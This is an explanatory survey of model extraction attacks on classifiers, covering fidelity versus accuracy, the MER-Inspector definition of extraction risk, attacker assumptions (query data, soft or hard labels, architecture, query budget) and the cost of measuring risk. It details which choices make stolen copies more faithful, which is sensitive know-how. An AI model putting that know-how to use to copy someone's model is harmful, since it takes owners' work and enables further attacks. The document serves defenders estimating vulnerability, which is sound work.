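# Estimating how vulnerable a trained classifier is to model extraction without training a surrogate

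## Model extraction and what it means for a classifier to be vulnerable

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers uses those answers to train a copy. The usual target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into ten kinds of object or loan applications into accept and reject. Companies often sell access to a classifier through an online interface while keeping its weights and training data private. Customers can still collect its answers and use them as examples to train another model.

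Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the attack was practical. They trained simple models, logistic regressions and decision trees, in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two online machine learning providers. They then built copies that matched the originals on every input they tried. Copies of deep neural networks tend to match less completely, and how closely they match varies from network to network. An owner who wants to know how closely an attacker could copy a particular network can carry out the attack, or predict the result from properties of the network without training a copy.

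### How the copying works

The classifier under attack is the victim model and the copy is the surrogate model (many papers write "target" and "substitute"). The attacker first gathers inputs of roughly the right kind, such as photographs from the web if the victim classifies photographs. These inputs need no labels, because the attacker sends them to the victim and uses its answers as labels to train the surrogate in the usual way. The inputs sent to the victim are the query set. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make, given fees, rate limits and the risk of detection.

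Interfaces differ in how much they return. For a picture of a cat, one might give the full list of class probabilities, say 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for dog. This is a soft label. Another might return only "cat", a hard label. The soft label tells the attacker more per query, because it shows which class came second and how near it came. The difference enters the training directly. Surrogates usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

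$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the surrogate's. With a soft label every class contributes a term. With a hard label $p_k$ is 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest, so only one term survives.

Many attacks repeat the cycle, using a rough first surrogate to choose the next inputs, such as those on which it is least certain. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal query set as the one that yields the most information about the victim within the query budget. Real attacks approximate this by active learning (picking the most informative inputs from a pool) or by generating artificial inputs.

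### Accurate copies and faithful copies

A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) organised the field around this distinction. Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate predicts the true class. Fidelity, which some papers call agreement, is the share on which it predicts the same class as the victim, right or wrong. The two would be equal if the victim made no mistakes. Real victims do make mistakes, which an attacker should reproduce for fidelity but avoid for accuracy.

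Ten invented test images make the difference visible:

| Image | True class | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 7 | dog | fox | dog | fox |
| 8 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 9 | fox | fox | fox | dog |
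| 10 | fox | fox | cat | fox |

The victim is right on eight images and wrong on images 3 and 7. Surrogate A is right on nine, which makes it more accurate than the victim, but it matches the victim on only seven. Surrogate B is right on seven and matches the victim on nine, including both of the victim's mistakes.

The accuracies of the victim and the surrogate limit how high or low fidelity can be. If the victim is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the surrogate on a share $b$, both are right, and so agree, on at least $a + b - 1$. Fidelity also cannot exceed $1 - |a - b|$, because the models must differ on enough inputs to account for the gap in accuracy. Surrogate A's fidelity is at the lower limit (0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7) and Surrogate B's is at the upper one. When both models are accurate, the limits are close together. One of the victims that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had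 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and their best surrogate had 93.29%. Its fidelity therefore had to be between about 89% and 97.5%, and they measured 93.99%.

A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ much more when the victim is often wrong. *RECAST* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing a classifier from few answers with the help of counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have received the other verdict. One of its victims predicts reoffending from the COMPAS dataset and is right only 66.96% of the time. At a query size of 100, a simpler rival method produced a surrogate with 59.83% accuracy and 70.04% fidelity, while the new method's surrogate had lower accuracy (55.80%) but higher fidelity (75.60%). On US census data, the simpler method's surrogate was almost nine points more accurate (73.56% against 64.73%),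 but the two had nearly the same fidelity (86.41% and 86.61%). The paper describes the more accurate surrogate as trailing substantially on fidelity, which is hard to square with a gap of 0.2 points, though the gap widens to about three points at the larger query size.

Agreement and the surrogate's accuracy often move together, though, because degrading the copy lowers both. *ADS-C* (2026) tests a defence that distorts the probabilities an interface returns without changing the top class. Under one strong setting, agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.49 to 0.31 on the harder CIFAR-100, and the surrogate's accuracy fell with it.

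The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that fidelity is convenient to measure because it requires only the victim's answers, not true labels. An attacker can hold some answers back from training and check progress against them.

A fidelity figure also covers only the kind of inputs on which it was measured. Tramèr and colleagues already reported two figures, one for test data and one for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. For neural networks, the choice of inputs can change the figure greatly. When Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier of clothing images, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) and 60.2% on random noise. Most papers report fidelity on test data.

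High fidelity also doesn't determine a single copy. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) generated thousands of near-equivalents of each extracted surrogate by randomly switching off a few internal units. On an income prediction task, where fidelity remained high, they could find a variant that contradicted the original surrogate on 8 to 10% of people. Because all the variants came from one surrogate per attack and dataset, the result is weaker evidence of how much independent attackers' copies would differ. An owner should still read "95% fidelity" as an average.

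### The definition of extraction risk

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, give the definition that a predictor needs as its target. Let $f_v$ be the victim, $f_s$ a surrogate and $P$ the distribution of inputs that matter. Fidelity is the probability that the two models give their highest score to the same class:

$$F(f_s, f_v) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\arg\max f_s(x) = \arg\max f_v(x)\right].$$

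An attack $\mathcal{A}(C, S)$ combines the attacker's capabilities $C$, meaning data, access and budget, with a strategy $S$ for choosing queries and training on the answers. Many different surrogates can come out of the same attack, depending on random starting weights and the order of the data. Call the set of them $\mathcal{F}_{\mathcal{A}}(C, S)$. Extraction risk is the best fidelity in that set:

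$$\text{Risk}(f_v) = \max_{f_s \in \mathcal{F}_{\mathcal{A}}(C, S)} F(f_s, f_v).$$

"Risk" here is a fidelity between 0 and 1. It does not measure how likely an attack is or how much one would cost the owner. Nobody can search the whole set of surrogates, so every measured value is the fidelity of the best surrogate actually trained, which is a lower bound on the risk. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues train one surrogate per victim for 100 passes through the data and record the highest test fidelity it reaches during training.

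Surrogates trained on a victim's answers fall short of a fidelity of 1 even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's own training inputs, starting weights and data order, so that only irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic still varied, and fidelity on the clothing images peaked at 93.7%. If the victim's answers are partly random, the ceiling is lower still. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies victims that encode inputs randomly and so can assign the same image different classes from one query to the next. An owner can repeat queries to such a victim and use the consistency of its answers to estimate the best agreement any surrogate can expect when each comparison uses a single query. The estimate is slightly too high in ambiguous cases. It requires no training, but it helps only with victims that answer randomly.

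Some of the agreement between a surrogate and its victim would exist without the attack. Two competent classifiers for the same task will agree on most inputs because both are mostly right. One victim in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained only on the public labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, agreed with it 95.11% of the time on a measure based on each model's top five classes. The same network trained on the victim's answers reached 96.24%, and the formula counts all of that agreement towards the attack's success. It therefore makes more sense to compare extraction risk between two classifiers for the same task than between a clothing classifier and a tumour classifier, where much of the gap may reflect how easy the tasks are.

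The notation $\text{Risk}(f_v)$ is a little misleading because it includes only the victim, while the risk also depends heavily on $C$ and $S$. For the CIFAR-10 victim mentioned earlier, a surrogate trained in the ordinary way on 250 queries reached 53.61% fidelity. With the same 250 queries and MixMatch, a training method that also learns from images the attacker never sent to the victim, it reached 88.79%. With 4,000 queries, the two figures were 87.37% and 93.99%. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) treat two attacks as comparable only when the relevant parts of the setting match, including the attacker's knowledge, the outputs returned and the query budget.

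Extraction risk thus depends on both the victim and the attacker, so anyone who predicts it from the victim alone has to assume something about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker, reasoning that an owner cannot know who will attack or how. One could instead average over several plausible attackers, but that would require some idea of how common each one is. The choice would hardly matter if a stronger attacker raised fidelity by a similar amount for every victim, since the victims would stay in the same order of risk. If the order changes between attackers, a score computed from the victim can rank victims correctly for one attacker and incorrectly for another. Only experiments can show whether the order changes.

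### What owners stand to lose, and why they want an estimate early

The most obvious loss is the value of the model. Tramèr and colleagues describe a customer who extracts a pay-per-query model to stop paying for it, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) adds the case of a thief who opens a rival service at lower prices. The thief skips most of the original expense. Jagielski and colleagues mention a model whose training cost 61,000 US dollars per run in hardware alone, and note that finding a good design often costs more than the final training. In a joint security advisory on Chinese AI developers, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), state that firms that trained on the answers of American language models significantly shortened their development and reduced their training costs. Those firms wanted the models' capabilities, a goal closer to accuracy than to fidelity.

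The other loss is harder to value in money. An attacker can use the surrogate to prepare further attacks in private. A spammer, for example, can test thousands of messages on a copy of a filter without the owner seeing them, then send only those that pass. Having the copy's weights also makes it easier to compute adversarial examples or to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Fidelity matters most for these purposes, since an input that fools the copy is useful only if it also fools the victim.

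Extraction risk is a fidelity, so it fits this second danger better than the first. It is still relevant to lost sales because, by the limits given earlier, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a 90% accurate victim must be at least 85% accurate.

Owners would like the estimate before release, when they can still easily choose a different architecture, return only hard labels or cap queries. After release, they can't take back the answers the model has already given. Zhang and colleagues argue that running known attacks is a poor substitute for an estimate because it is resource-intensive and understates the danger from attacks that nobody has invented yet. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list the standard measures as extraction accuracy, fidelity, efficiency (accuracy gained for the queries used), transferability (how well the copy does on related tasks) and similarity of parameters, all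 of which require a finished copy. They also call existing theory insufficient for quantifying how extractable a model is.

Researchers test a proposed vulnerability score by computing it for a collection of victims, measuring the extraction risk of each, and reporting how well the two correlate. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely the two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Kendall coefficient depends only on rank. It is the share of pairs of victims that both quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means the two quantities agree on the order of three pairs in four.

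## What the attacker is assumed to have

Extraction risk depends on the attacker's capabilities, and papers on model extraction assume very different ones. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knew. They distinguished four kinds of query data: the victim's original data, other images of the same subject matter, unrelated images, and no real images at all. They combined these with three kinds of output (hard labels, soft labels, and explanations or gradients) and with whether the surrogate had the victim's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11.

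Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only within one combination, because an attack that works without real images solves a harder problem than one that starts from the victim's training set. Few of the papers stated their assumptions explicitly, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most of them from the experiments. Their scheme leaves out the query budget, which they want papers to report next to the result, and the use of pre-trained networks, which papers often don't mention.

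*Attackers Can Do Better* isolates the effect of each assumption by changing it while holding the rest fixed. It tests 180 attack configurations on CIFAR-10, combining three surrogate architectures, three sources of query images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. It applies each configuration to three victims that return only hard labels. SimpleNet is a small network with about 5 million weights and 91.76% accuracy. The other two are ResNet-34s, a common design with about 21 million weights. One was trained from random weights and is 93.61% accurate, and the other was pre-trained on ImageNet and is 97.14% accurate.

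### Query data

The source of the query images strongly affects fidelity. The table gives the fidelity of a surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-34), after 45,000 queries.

| Query images | SimpleNet victim | ResNet-34 from scratch | Pre-trained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| Related photographs (CINIC-10) | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
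| Generated images | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |

CINIC-10 is a collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object, and the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the attacker scored about 4 points lower with CINIC-10 photographs than with original images, and about 16 points lower with generated images. At 1,000 queries, the gap between CINIC-10 and original images was 11 points (71.49% against 82.50%). For all three victims, 1,000 original images produced a more faithful surrogate than 45,000 generated ones.

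These figures also show that the order of victims, from easiest to hardest to copy, can change with the attacker's images. With either set of real photographs, the pre-trained ResNet-34 was the easiest victim to copy and SimpleNet the hardest. With generated images the order reversed. There are only three victims, and results with generated images were noisy, since fidelity to the pre-trained victim fell between 5,000 and 20,000 queries before rising again. But when SimpleNet served as the surrogate, it reached 68.35% fidelity to the SimpleNet victim and 51.01% to the pre-trained one, a gap too wide to put down to noise. A score computed from the victim alone therefore can't rank these victims correctly for every attacker.

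Attackers with the wrong data may not notice how poorly their surrogate matches the victim. An attacker who checked the surrogate of the pre-trained victim on held-back generated images would have measured 97.50% fidelity, but its fidelity on real test images was 74.00%. With CINIC-10, the estimate from held-back images was too low (83.48%, compared with 91.76% on test images), because CINIC-10's photographs are harder to classify than CIFAR-10's.

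Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, changed the query data for a much larger set of victims, public image classifiers collected from the web. In their standard attack, the attacker queried the victim with half of its own training images and received soft labels. When they used a subset of ImageNet instead, average surrogate accuracy fell by 19.0% on CIFAR-10, 27.8% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 41.7% on CIFAR-100. It fell by 21.4% on a dataset of 200 bird species, even though ImageNet contains many birds and the attacker had about 20 times as many images as before. They suspect that accuracy fell more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's photographs resemble CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles more than they resemble house numbers.

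The paper's text does not specify whether these falls are percentage points or relative changes. The difference is modest for CIFAR-10, where the standard surrogates averaged 79.6% of the victims' accuracy, so a relative fall of 19.0% would be at most 15 points. The figures also measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.991 across 389 victims in the standard attack.

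In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use a toy classifier to explain why unrelated images can help an attacker. The boundary between its two classes is a straight line, so an attacker can work it out from queries anywhere along it, including places where no real input falls. If the boundary bends outside the region of real inputs, queries out there reveal the bends and little about the boundary inside the region. One bend on each side raises the number of quantities to estimate from one to five, and further bends raise it to nine.

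They then built victims that behave this way. Whenever the original classifier was not confident about an input, a second module returned a plausible but meaningless prediction. The accuracy of surrogates trained with extra unrelated queries fell towards that of surrogates trained without them, and sometimes below it. Attackers with few real images lost the most because they had relied more on the extra queries. Against the unmodified CIFAR-10 victim, extra queries had improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by no more than 1.4% for one with half of them.

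Attackers with no real images have usually needed many queries. Most of the earlier attacks of this kind that *Attackers Can Do Better* lists for CIFAR-10 used between one and 30 million. Using only 10,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion, the paper's own attack reached 78.55% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Stable Diffusion learned from real photographs, so the attacker still had knowledge of what the inputs look like, through a free tool. The result is therefore not a clear counterexample to the conclusion of Shafran and colleagues that an attacker cannot save on both data and queries unless unrelated queries happen to be informative. Oliynyk and colleagues classify such attacks as data-free but acknowledge that the attacks implicitly use real data.

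### Soft and hard labels

*Attackers Can Do Better* reviews earlier studies, and every one that compared soft labels with hard labels found that soft labels produce better surrogates. The size of the benefit varies widely. One attack that sent 10,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 victim reached 77.29% fidelity with soft labels and 64.23% with hard ones, while another reached 77.80% and 75.40%. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 unrelated images and obtained a surrogate accuracy of 88.20% with soft labels and 53.60% with hard ones.

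Shafran and colleagues found that an attacker who already has the victim's training images gains almost nothing from querying the victim with them. Surrogates trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels and the dataset's true labels all reached nearly the same accuracy at about the same speed. In further tests, soft labels did help attackers who had few of the original images and whose other queries looked very different from those images.

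The two sets of results are consistent if the value of a soft label depends on the query. The top class carries most of the information for a clear photograph of a cat, but it is close to arbitrary for an image that belongs to none of the classes, where the full list of probabilities likely reveals more about how the victim works. Returning only hard labels would then protect an owner mainly against attackers with poor data.

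### Whether the attacker is stealing a model or buying labels

If the true labels are as useful as the victim's outputs, it is unclear what the attacker has stolen. Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker with data like the victim's uses the victim mainly as a labelling service. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, their attacker reached 79.21% accuracy against the victim's 95.54%, and with 50% it reached 92.09%. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker reached 77.85% with 10% of the training data and 81.94% with 50%, against the victim's 83.64%. The attacker still had to collect the data and train the network, and could have bought the labels elsewhere.

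Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about 2,000 US dollars at Google's rates and 2,400 at Amazon's. At Amazon's rates, an attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper than labelling only if each answer costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker with 3,000 images could pay up to 80 cents per answer. The second comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because 3,000 images are only 5% of the dataset, and even with 10% the surrogate scored 16 points below the victim. Shafran and colleagues conclude that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat.

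One of the surrogates in *Attackers Can Do Better* supports this reading. It was a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the victim's answers to 45,000 original images. It was 96.67% accurate, compared with 93.61% for the victim, so much of its accuracy came from its pre-training and the images.

The argument is weaker where labels are expensive or unavailable elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical labels may have no cheaper source than the victim. The argument is weaker still for a lender's decisions to accept or reject applicants, because no outside service has access to the lender's policy. Here the labels are a large part of what the owner paid for, and taking them in bulk is closer to theft than the CIFAR-10 example suggests.

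Their experiments also measure accuracy and leave high-fidelity extraction out of scope. An attacker who wants a stand-in for preparing further attacks needs it to reproduce the victim's mistakes, which a labelling service cannot provide. Still, the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests a similar conclusion for fidelity: training on the victim's answers instead of the public labels raised agreement with the victim by only about one point. When an attacker has the victim's own data, high fidelity may therefore reflect how learnable the task is more than any leak through the interface.

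### Architecture and starting weights

Attackers can often find out what kind of network they face. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, point out that marketplaces such as Amazon's list the architectures and training settings of the models they offer. They ran three existing attacks both with the victim's architecture and with a different one. On CIFAR-10 the mismatch made no real difference, and fidelity rose by up to half a point. On clothing images, where the victim was LeNet-5, a small early network, the mismatch lowered fidelity by 2 to 17 points, depending on the attack.

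Matching the victim's architecture isn't always the attacker's best choice. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, with only 1,000 original images to learn from, a ResNet-18 surrogate copied the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch better than a ResNet-34 surrogate did (82.50% against 78.74%). With 45,000 images, the two surrogates were level. The paper concludes that the surrogate's size should suit the amount and difficulty of the attacker's data, regardless of the victim's size.

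Results from Zhang, Li and colleagues are consistent with that. When they replaced their ResNet-18 surrogate with a much larger network, average surrogate accuracy fell by 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. Undertraining may be part of the reason, since their standard surrogates were trained for only 30 passes through the data.

Unless the network began as a public backbone, its starting weights are harder to obtain, because they are usually random numbers that the owner has no reason to publish. Xiao and colleagues estimated some of these weights from the victim's outputs. The estimates were rough, about 6% closer to the victim's weights than random ones on CIFAR-10 and 16% closer on clothing images. Surrogates that started from them gained 0.4 to 2.0 points of fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 17.8 points on clothing images.

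### Query budget

More queries help, but each one helps less than the last. When a pre-trained ResNet-34 copied the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, using original images and hard labels, fidelity rose as follows:

| Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.74% |
| 5,000 | 87.24% |
| 10,000 | 90.51% |
| 20,000 | 92.39% |
| 45,000 | 93.50% |

The last 25,000 queries added about one point, so a cap of 20,000 would hardly have hindered this attacker, while a cap of 1,000 would have lowered the score by 15 points. The curve is steeper for an attacker without a pre-trained network. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on the same victim's answers rose from 51.01% at 1,000 queries to 91.41% at 45,000.

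An attacker can get more from a fixed number of queries by selecting them carefully, though better data would help more. With 10,000 generated images, active learning added 3.3 to 5.2 points of fidelity over random selection. With 1,000, the difference was between −1.8 and +1.9 points, probably because a surrogate trained on so few answers can't yet be used to identify informative images.

Raw query counts also mean little without the size of the task. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest relating them to the size of the victim model or its training set. Twenty million queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier come to 400 per training image, while the largest budget in *Attackers Can Do Better* is 0.9 per training image.

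### The worst-case attacker

For each of these assumptions, Zhang, Hu and colleagues choose the value they consider most favourable to the attacker. Their worst-case attacker has all of the victim's training inputs without the labels, receives soft labels, knows the architecture and initial weights, and has no query limit. They describe this as the union of what existing attackers have had. Because such an attacker can query the victim with the whole training set, the researchers expect nearly maximal fidelity even if the queries are not chosen cleverly. Assuming shared initial weights also simplifies the mathematics behind their complexity score.

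They assume this much because the owner cannot know who will attack or how. That reason justifies caution about the attacker's data and methods, but it applies less to the outputs and the query limit, which the owner sets. Owners also know something about how public their data is. If a hospital's classifier classifies the hospital's own unpublished scans and returns only hard labels, the hospital faces a weaker attacker than the one assumed here, and a worst-case estimate will overstate its risk.

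An estimate that is cautious about the level of risk may also rank victims wrongly. An owner who chose among the three victims in *Attackers Can Do Better* by the worst case alone would pick the wrong one if the attacker had only generated images.

### Whether the worst case is a ceiling

If this attacker really is the worst case, no attacker with less access should do better. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured fidelities between 71.8% and 89.7% across 16 victims, and they use such measurements as the ground truth for testing their predictors. Other attackers have done better on similar tasks:

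| Source | Query data | Answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 16 victims | All training images | Soft labels | 71.8–89.7% |
| *Attackers Can Do Better*, SimpleNet copied by SimpleNet | 45,000 original images | Hard labels | 90.61% |
| Xiao and colleagues, standard attack with all training details | Training images | Soft labels | 94.25% |
| Xiao and colleagues, synthetic queries, standard training | Up to 50 million synthetic images | Soft labels | 91.35% |
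| Xiao and colleagues, synthetic queries, improved training | Up to 50 million synthetic images | Soft labels | 98.99% |

The 94.25% figure comes from the setting closest to the worst-case attacker's. Xiao and colleagues gave an existing attack the architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings of a ResNet trained on CIFAR images. They cite the result to show that ordinary training doesn't produce an exact copy even with full information, since the models still disagree on about one test image in 20. But the figure is also 4.5 points above the best that Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured.

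Their victims were different networks, which could explain some of the gap, but the training of the surrogates probably explains more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained each surrogate for 100 passes through the data, but trained most victims for 200 and those of a slower-learning design called LeViT for 400. They describe giving the surrogate the victim's architecture, settings and training images, but do not mention its initial weights.

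The accuracies also suggest that the surrogate's training was unfinished. One of their victims, a ResNet20, was 90.94% accurate, but its surrogate reached only 80.27% with the same design and the same images. By the limits given earlier, that difference alone keeps fidelity below 89.4%, and they measured 81.35%. An attacker who saw only hard labels trained a surrogate of SimpleNet, a victim of similar accuracy (91.76%), to 90.27% accuracy. The ResNet20's attacker had better information, so resistance to copying is unlikely to explain why its surrogate was ten points less accurate than SimpleNet's.

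The last two rows of the table show how much fidelity depends on how the surrogate is trained. Xiao and colleagues kept the total number of queries the same and changed the surrogate's starting weights, its width and the final stage of its training. Fidelity rose from 91.35% to 98.99%, although the attacker had none of the victim's training images. Among images altered to fool the surrogate, the share that also fooled the victim rose from 85.4% to 99.7%. Xiao and colleagues do not report applying the same changes to the attack that reached 94.25%, so it is unclear what fidelity an attacker with both advantages could reach.

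The experiments also fall short of the definition's "no query limit", because the attacker in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' work stops after querying the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. An attacker with no limit could also send millions of synthetic images, as Xiao and colleagues did. The measured values are therefore the fidelities achieved by a well-informed attacker with ordinary training, and the true extraction risk of those victims could be much higher.

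The shortfall may also differ between victims. The gains that Xiao and colleagues measured ranged from 0.7 points for one attack on a classifier of handwritten digits to 58.1 points for another on a classifier of news articles. In one attack, the house-number classifier was easier to copy than the news classifier under standard training (90.14% against 83.04%) but harder under improved training (96.01% against 98.52%). Those two victims perform different tasks, however, and the experiments did not test whether better training would also reorder victims built for the same task, which is the comparison an owner usually faces.

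## The cost of a full test and of cheaper estimates

An owner who measures extraction risk by running an attack has to answer the attack's queries and train a surrogate until its fidelity stops rising. Training takes nearly all the computation. In the simple attack that Zhang and colleagues use, the victim classifies each training image once, while the surrogate goes through the whole set 100 times. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so if the two models are the same size, answering the queries takes about 0.3% of the total.

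For a victim with nearly 40 million parameters, this attack took 2,980 seconds (about 50 minutes) on a machine with eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. Most owners could spare that much computing time. A full test takes more because a single surrogate is weak evidence of the best fidelity an attacker could reach.

### Repeating the attack

Some attacks succeed or fail depending on the random seed, which sets the surrogate's starting weights and other chance elements of training. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the attack used no real data and the target was a graph neural network (a model that classifies the nodes of a network, such as linked products). With three seeds, every surrogate collapsed (predicted the same class for every input) at all but the smallest query budget, and mean fidelity was 28.4%. In a rerun with ten seeds at the largest budget, six surrogates collapsed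 and mean fidelity was 44.1%. If each run has a 60% chance of collapsing, all three runs in a three-seed test will collapse about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), and an owner who stopped there would badly underestimate the risk.

Attacks that use real images probably give steadier results, but owners often need to distinguish between victims that are similarly vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues measured fidelities of 89.12% and 89.24% for two CIFAR-10 victims, DenseNet121 and DenseNet169. The gap is 0.12 points, or 12 images out of 10,000, and the choice of test images alone gives each figure an uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so one surrogate per victim is not enough to tell which is easier to copy.

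The owner also has to repeat the test for different attackers. Testing the 24 combinations of data, outputs and architecture that Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish, with three seeds each, would take about 60 hours at 2,980 seconds per surrogate. *Attackers Can Do Better* trained 180 surrogates per victim, which would take about six days at that rate, or 19 days with three seeds. These figures are rough because small query sets take less time, and active learning can take much longer because the attacker retrains the surrogate after each round of queries.

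Repeating the test is more expensive for a model like the one mentioned earlier, which cost 61,000 dollars per training run. If the surrogate were the same size and needed half as many passes through the same data, each repetition would cost about 30,000 dollars.

Liang, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, built a reusable test suite with four attacks, 11 surrogate models and six datasets, and ran it against commercial services. On one collection of face photographs, fidelity ranged from 63.53% for Amazon's emotion classifier to 83.98% for Microsoft's. They attribute part of the gap to Amazon's use of eight emotion labels where the others use seven. Randomly cropping and resizing the surrogate's training images, a routine option, changed fidelity by between −1.23 and +4.12 points, depending on the service and dataset, so a thorough test would have to try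 such options too.

### Why a measured risk goes out of date

Zhang and colleagues also object that testing by attack is not "future-proof". Because extraction risk is defined as a maximum, a new attack can raise the highest fidelity found but never lower it. A measured risk therefore reflects only the attacks known at the time of the test.

Measured fidelity can rise substantially as attacks improve. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an earlier attack on CIFAR-10 that reached 59.90% fidelity using 8,000 original images and hard labels. The paper's own attack reached 89.20% with 5,000 original images. The comparison is not exact, because the victims differed and the newer surrogate started from a pre-trained network. Attacks without real data also improved, from needing millions of queries to needing about 10,000. An owner who had relied on the older figures to cap customers at 50,000 queries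 would no longer have been protected against these attacks.

New attack methods do not always improve extraction. Against commercial services, Liang and colleagues found that active learning made queries only marginally more efficient and sometimes made attacks worse. Altering queries to lie near the victim's decision boundary had little effect on fidelity or even reduced it, contrary to earlier reports. Using more than 1.7 million queries to commercial services from 2020 to 2022, they also found that model updates affected attack results, so an owner who retrains a classifier needs to test it again even if attack methods have not changed.

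A score computed from the victim avoids only part of this problem. A better attack doesn't change the score, but the evidence that the score tracks fidelity comes from existing attacks. Zhang and colleagues validated their score mainly against the simple attack described above. If better attacks change how victims rank by fidelity, researchers will have to validate the score again.

### Cheaper estimates and the access they need

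The table lists the options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Estimate | Work for each victim | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rating | None | None | The same rating for every model |
| Property of the model | Looking it up, or one pass over a test set | Depends on the property; for accuracy, the victim's answers and labelled test inputs | A number to compare between victims |
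| Score from gradients | Gradients for some hundreds of inputs | Weights before and after training, and training inputs | A number to compare between victims |
| Pilot attack | Training on a few thousand answers | The victim's answers and suitable inputs | Fidelity at a small budget |
| Full attack | Training on a full query set | The victim's answers and the attacker's whole query set | Fidelity for one attacker |
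| Suite of attacks | Dozens or hundreds of surrogates | The same, for every attacker | The best fidelity among the attacks tried |

Methods that take less computation may need more access to the model. The gradient score that Zhang and colleagues propose depends on how much the victim's outputs changed during training, so the owner must have kept the starting weights. An outside auditor who can only send queries can't compute it, but can run a pilot attack.

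The number of parameters takes no effort to obtain, but it predicts fidelity poorly, even though a larger model might seem harder to copy. Across the 16 CIFAR-10 victims of Zhang and colleagues, its Pearson correlation with fidelity was −0.28 and its Kendall correlation was 0.15, both weak and with opposite signs. Victim accuracy tracked fidelity much better, and it takes almost no extra effort to obtain because owners have usually measured it already.

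### Ratings that ignore the model

*Model Extraction*, an entry in RAND's guide to AI security, rates the difficulty of the attack as "Low-Moderate" and its consequences as "High". It describes extraction as relatively easy without safeguards such as query limits, and harder for models with complex outputs. These ratings may persuade an owner to take the threat seriously, but they cannot help the owner choose between two image classifiers behind the same interface, because both get the same rating.

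Duddu and Rao (2019), in *AIRAVATA*, made the estimate depend on which attacks are available. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities and a table gives the probability of each quantity's values for every combination of its causes. It starts with five types of attack:

- copying the model's function through queries
- predicting its design from its answers with another machine-learning model
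- timing its calculations
- measuring its power consumption
- observing hardware activity such as memory access

Arrows lead from each attack to the attributes it can reveal. The six attributes are the number of layers, the type of layer, the number of parameters per layer, the activation function (the non-linear step applied inside the network), the parameter values and the settings of the training objective. The attacker's knowledge of the model is high if the attacker learns all six, medium for three to five and low for fewer. Duddu and Rao describe these thresholds as subjective.

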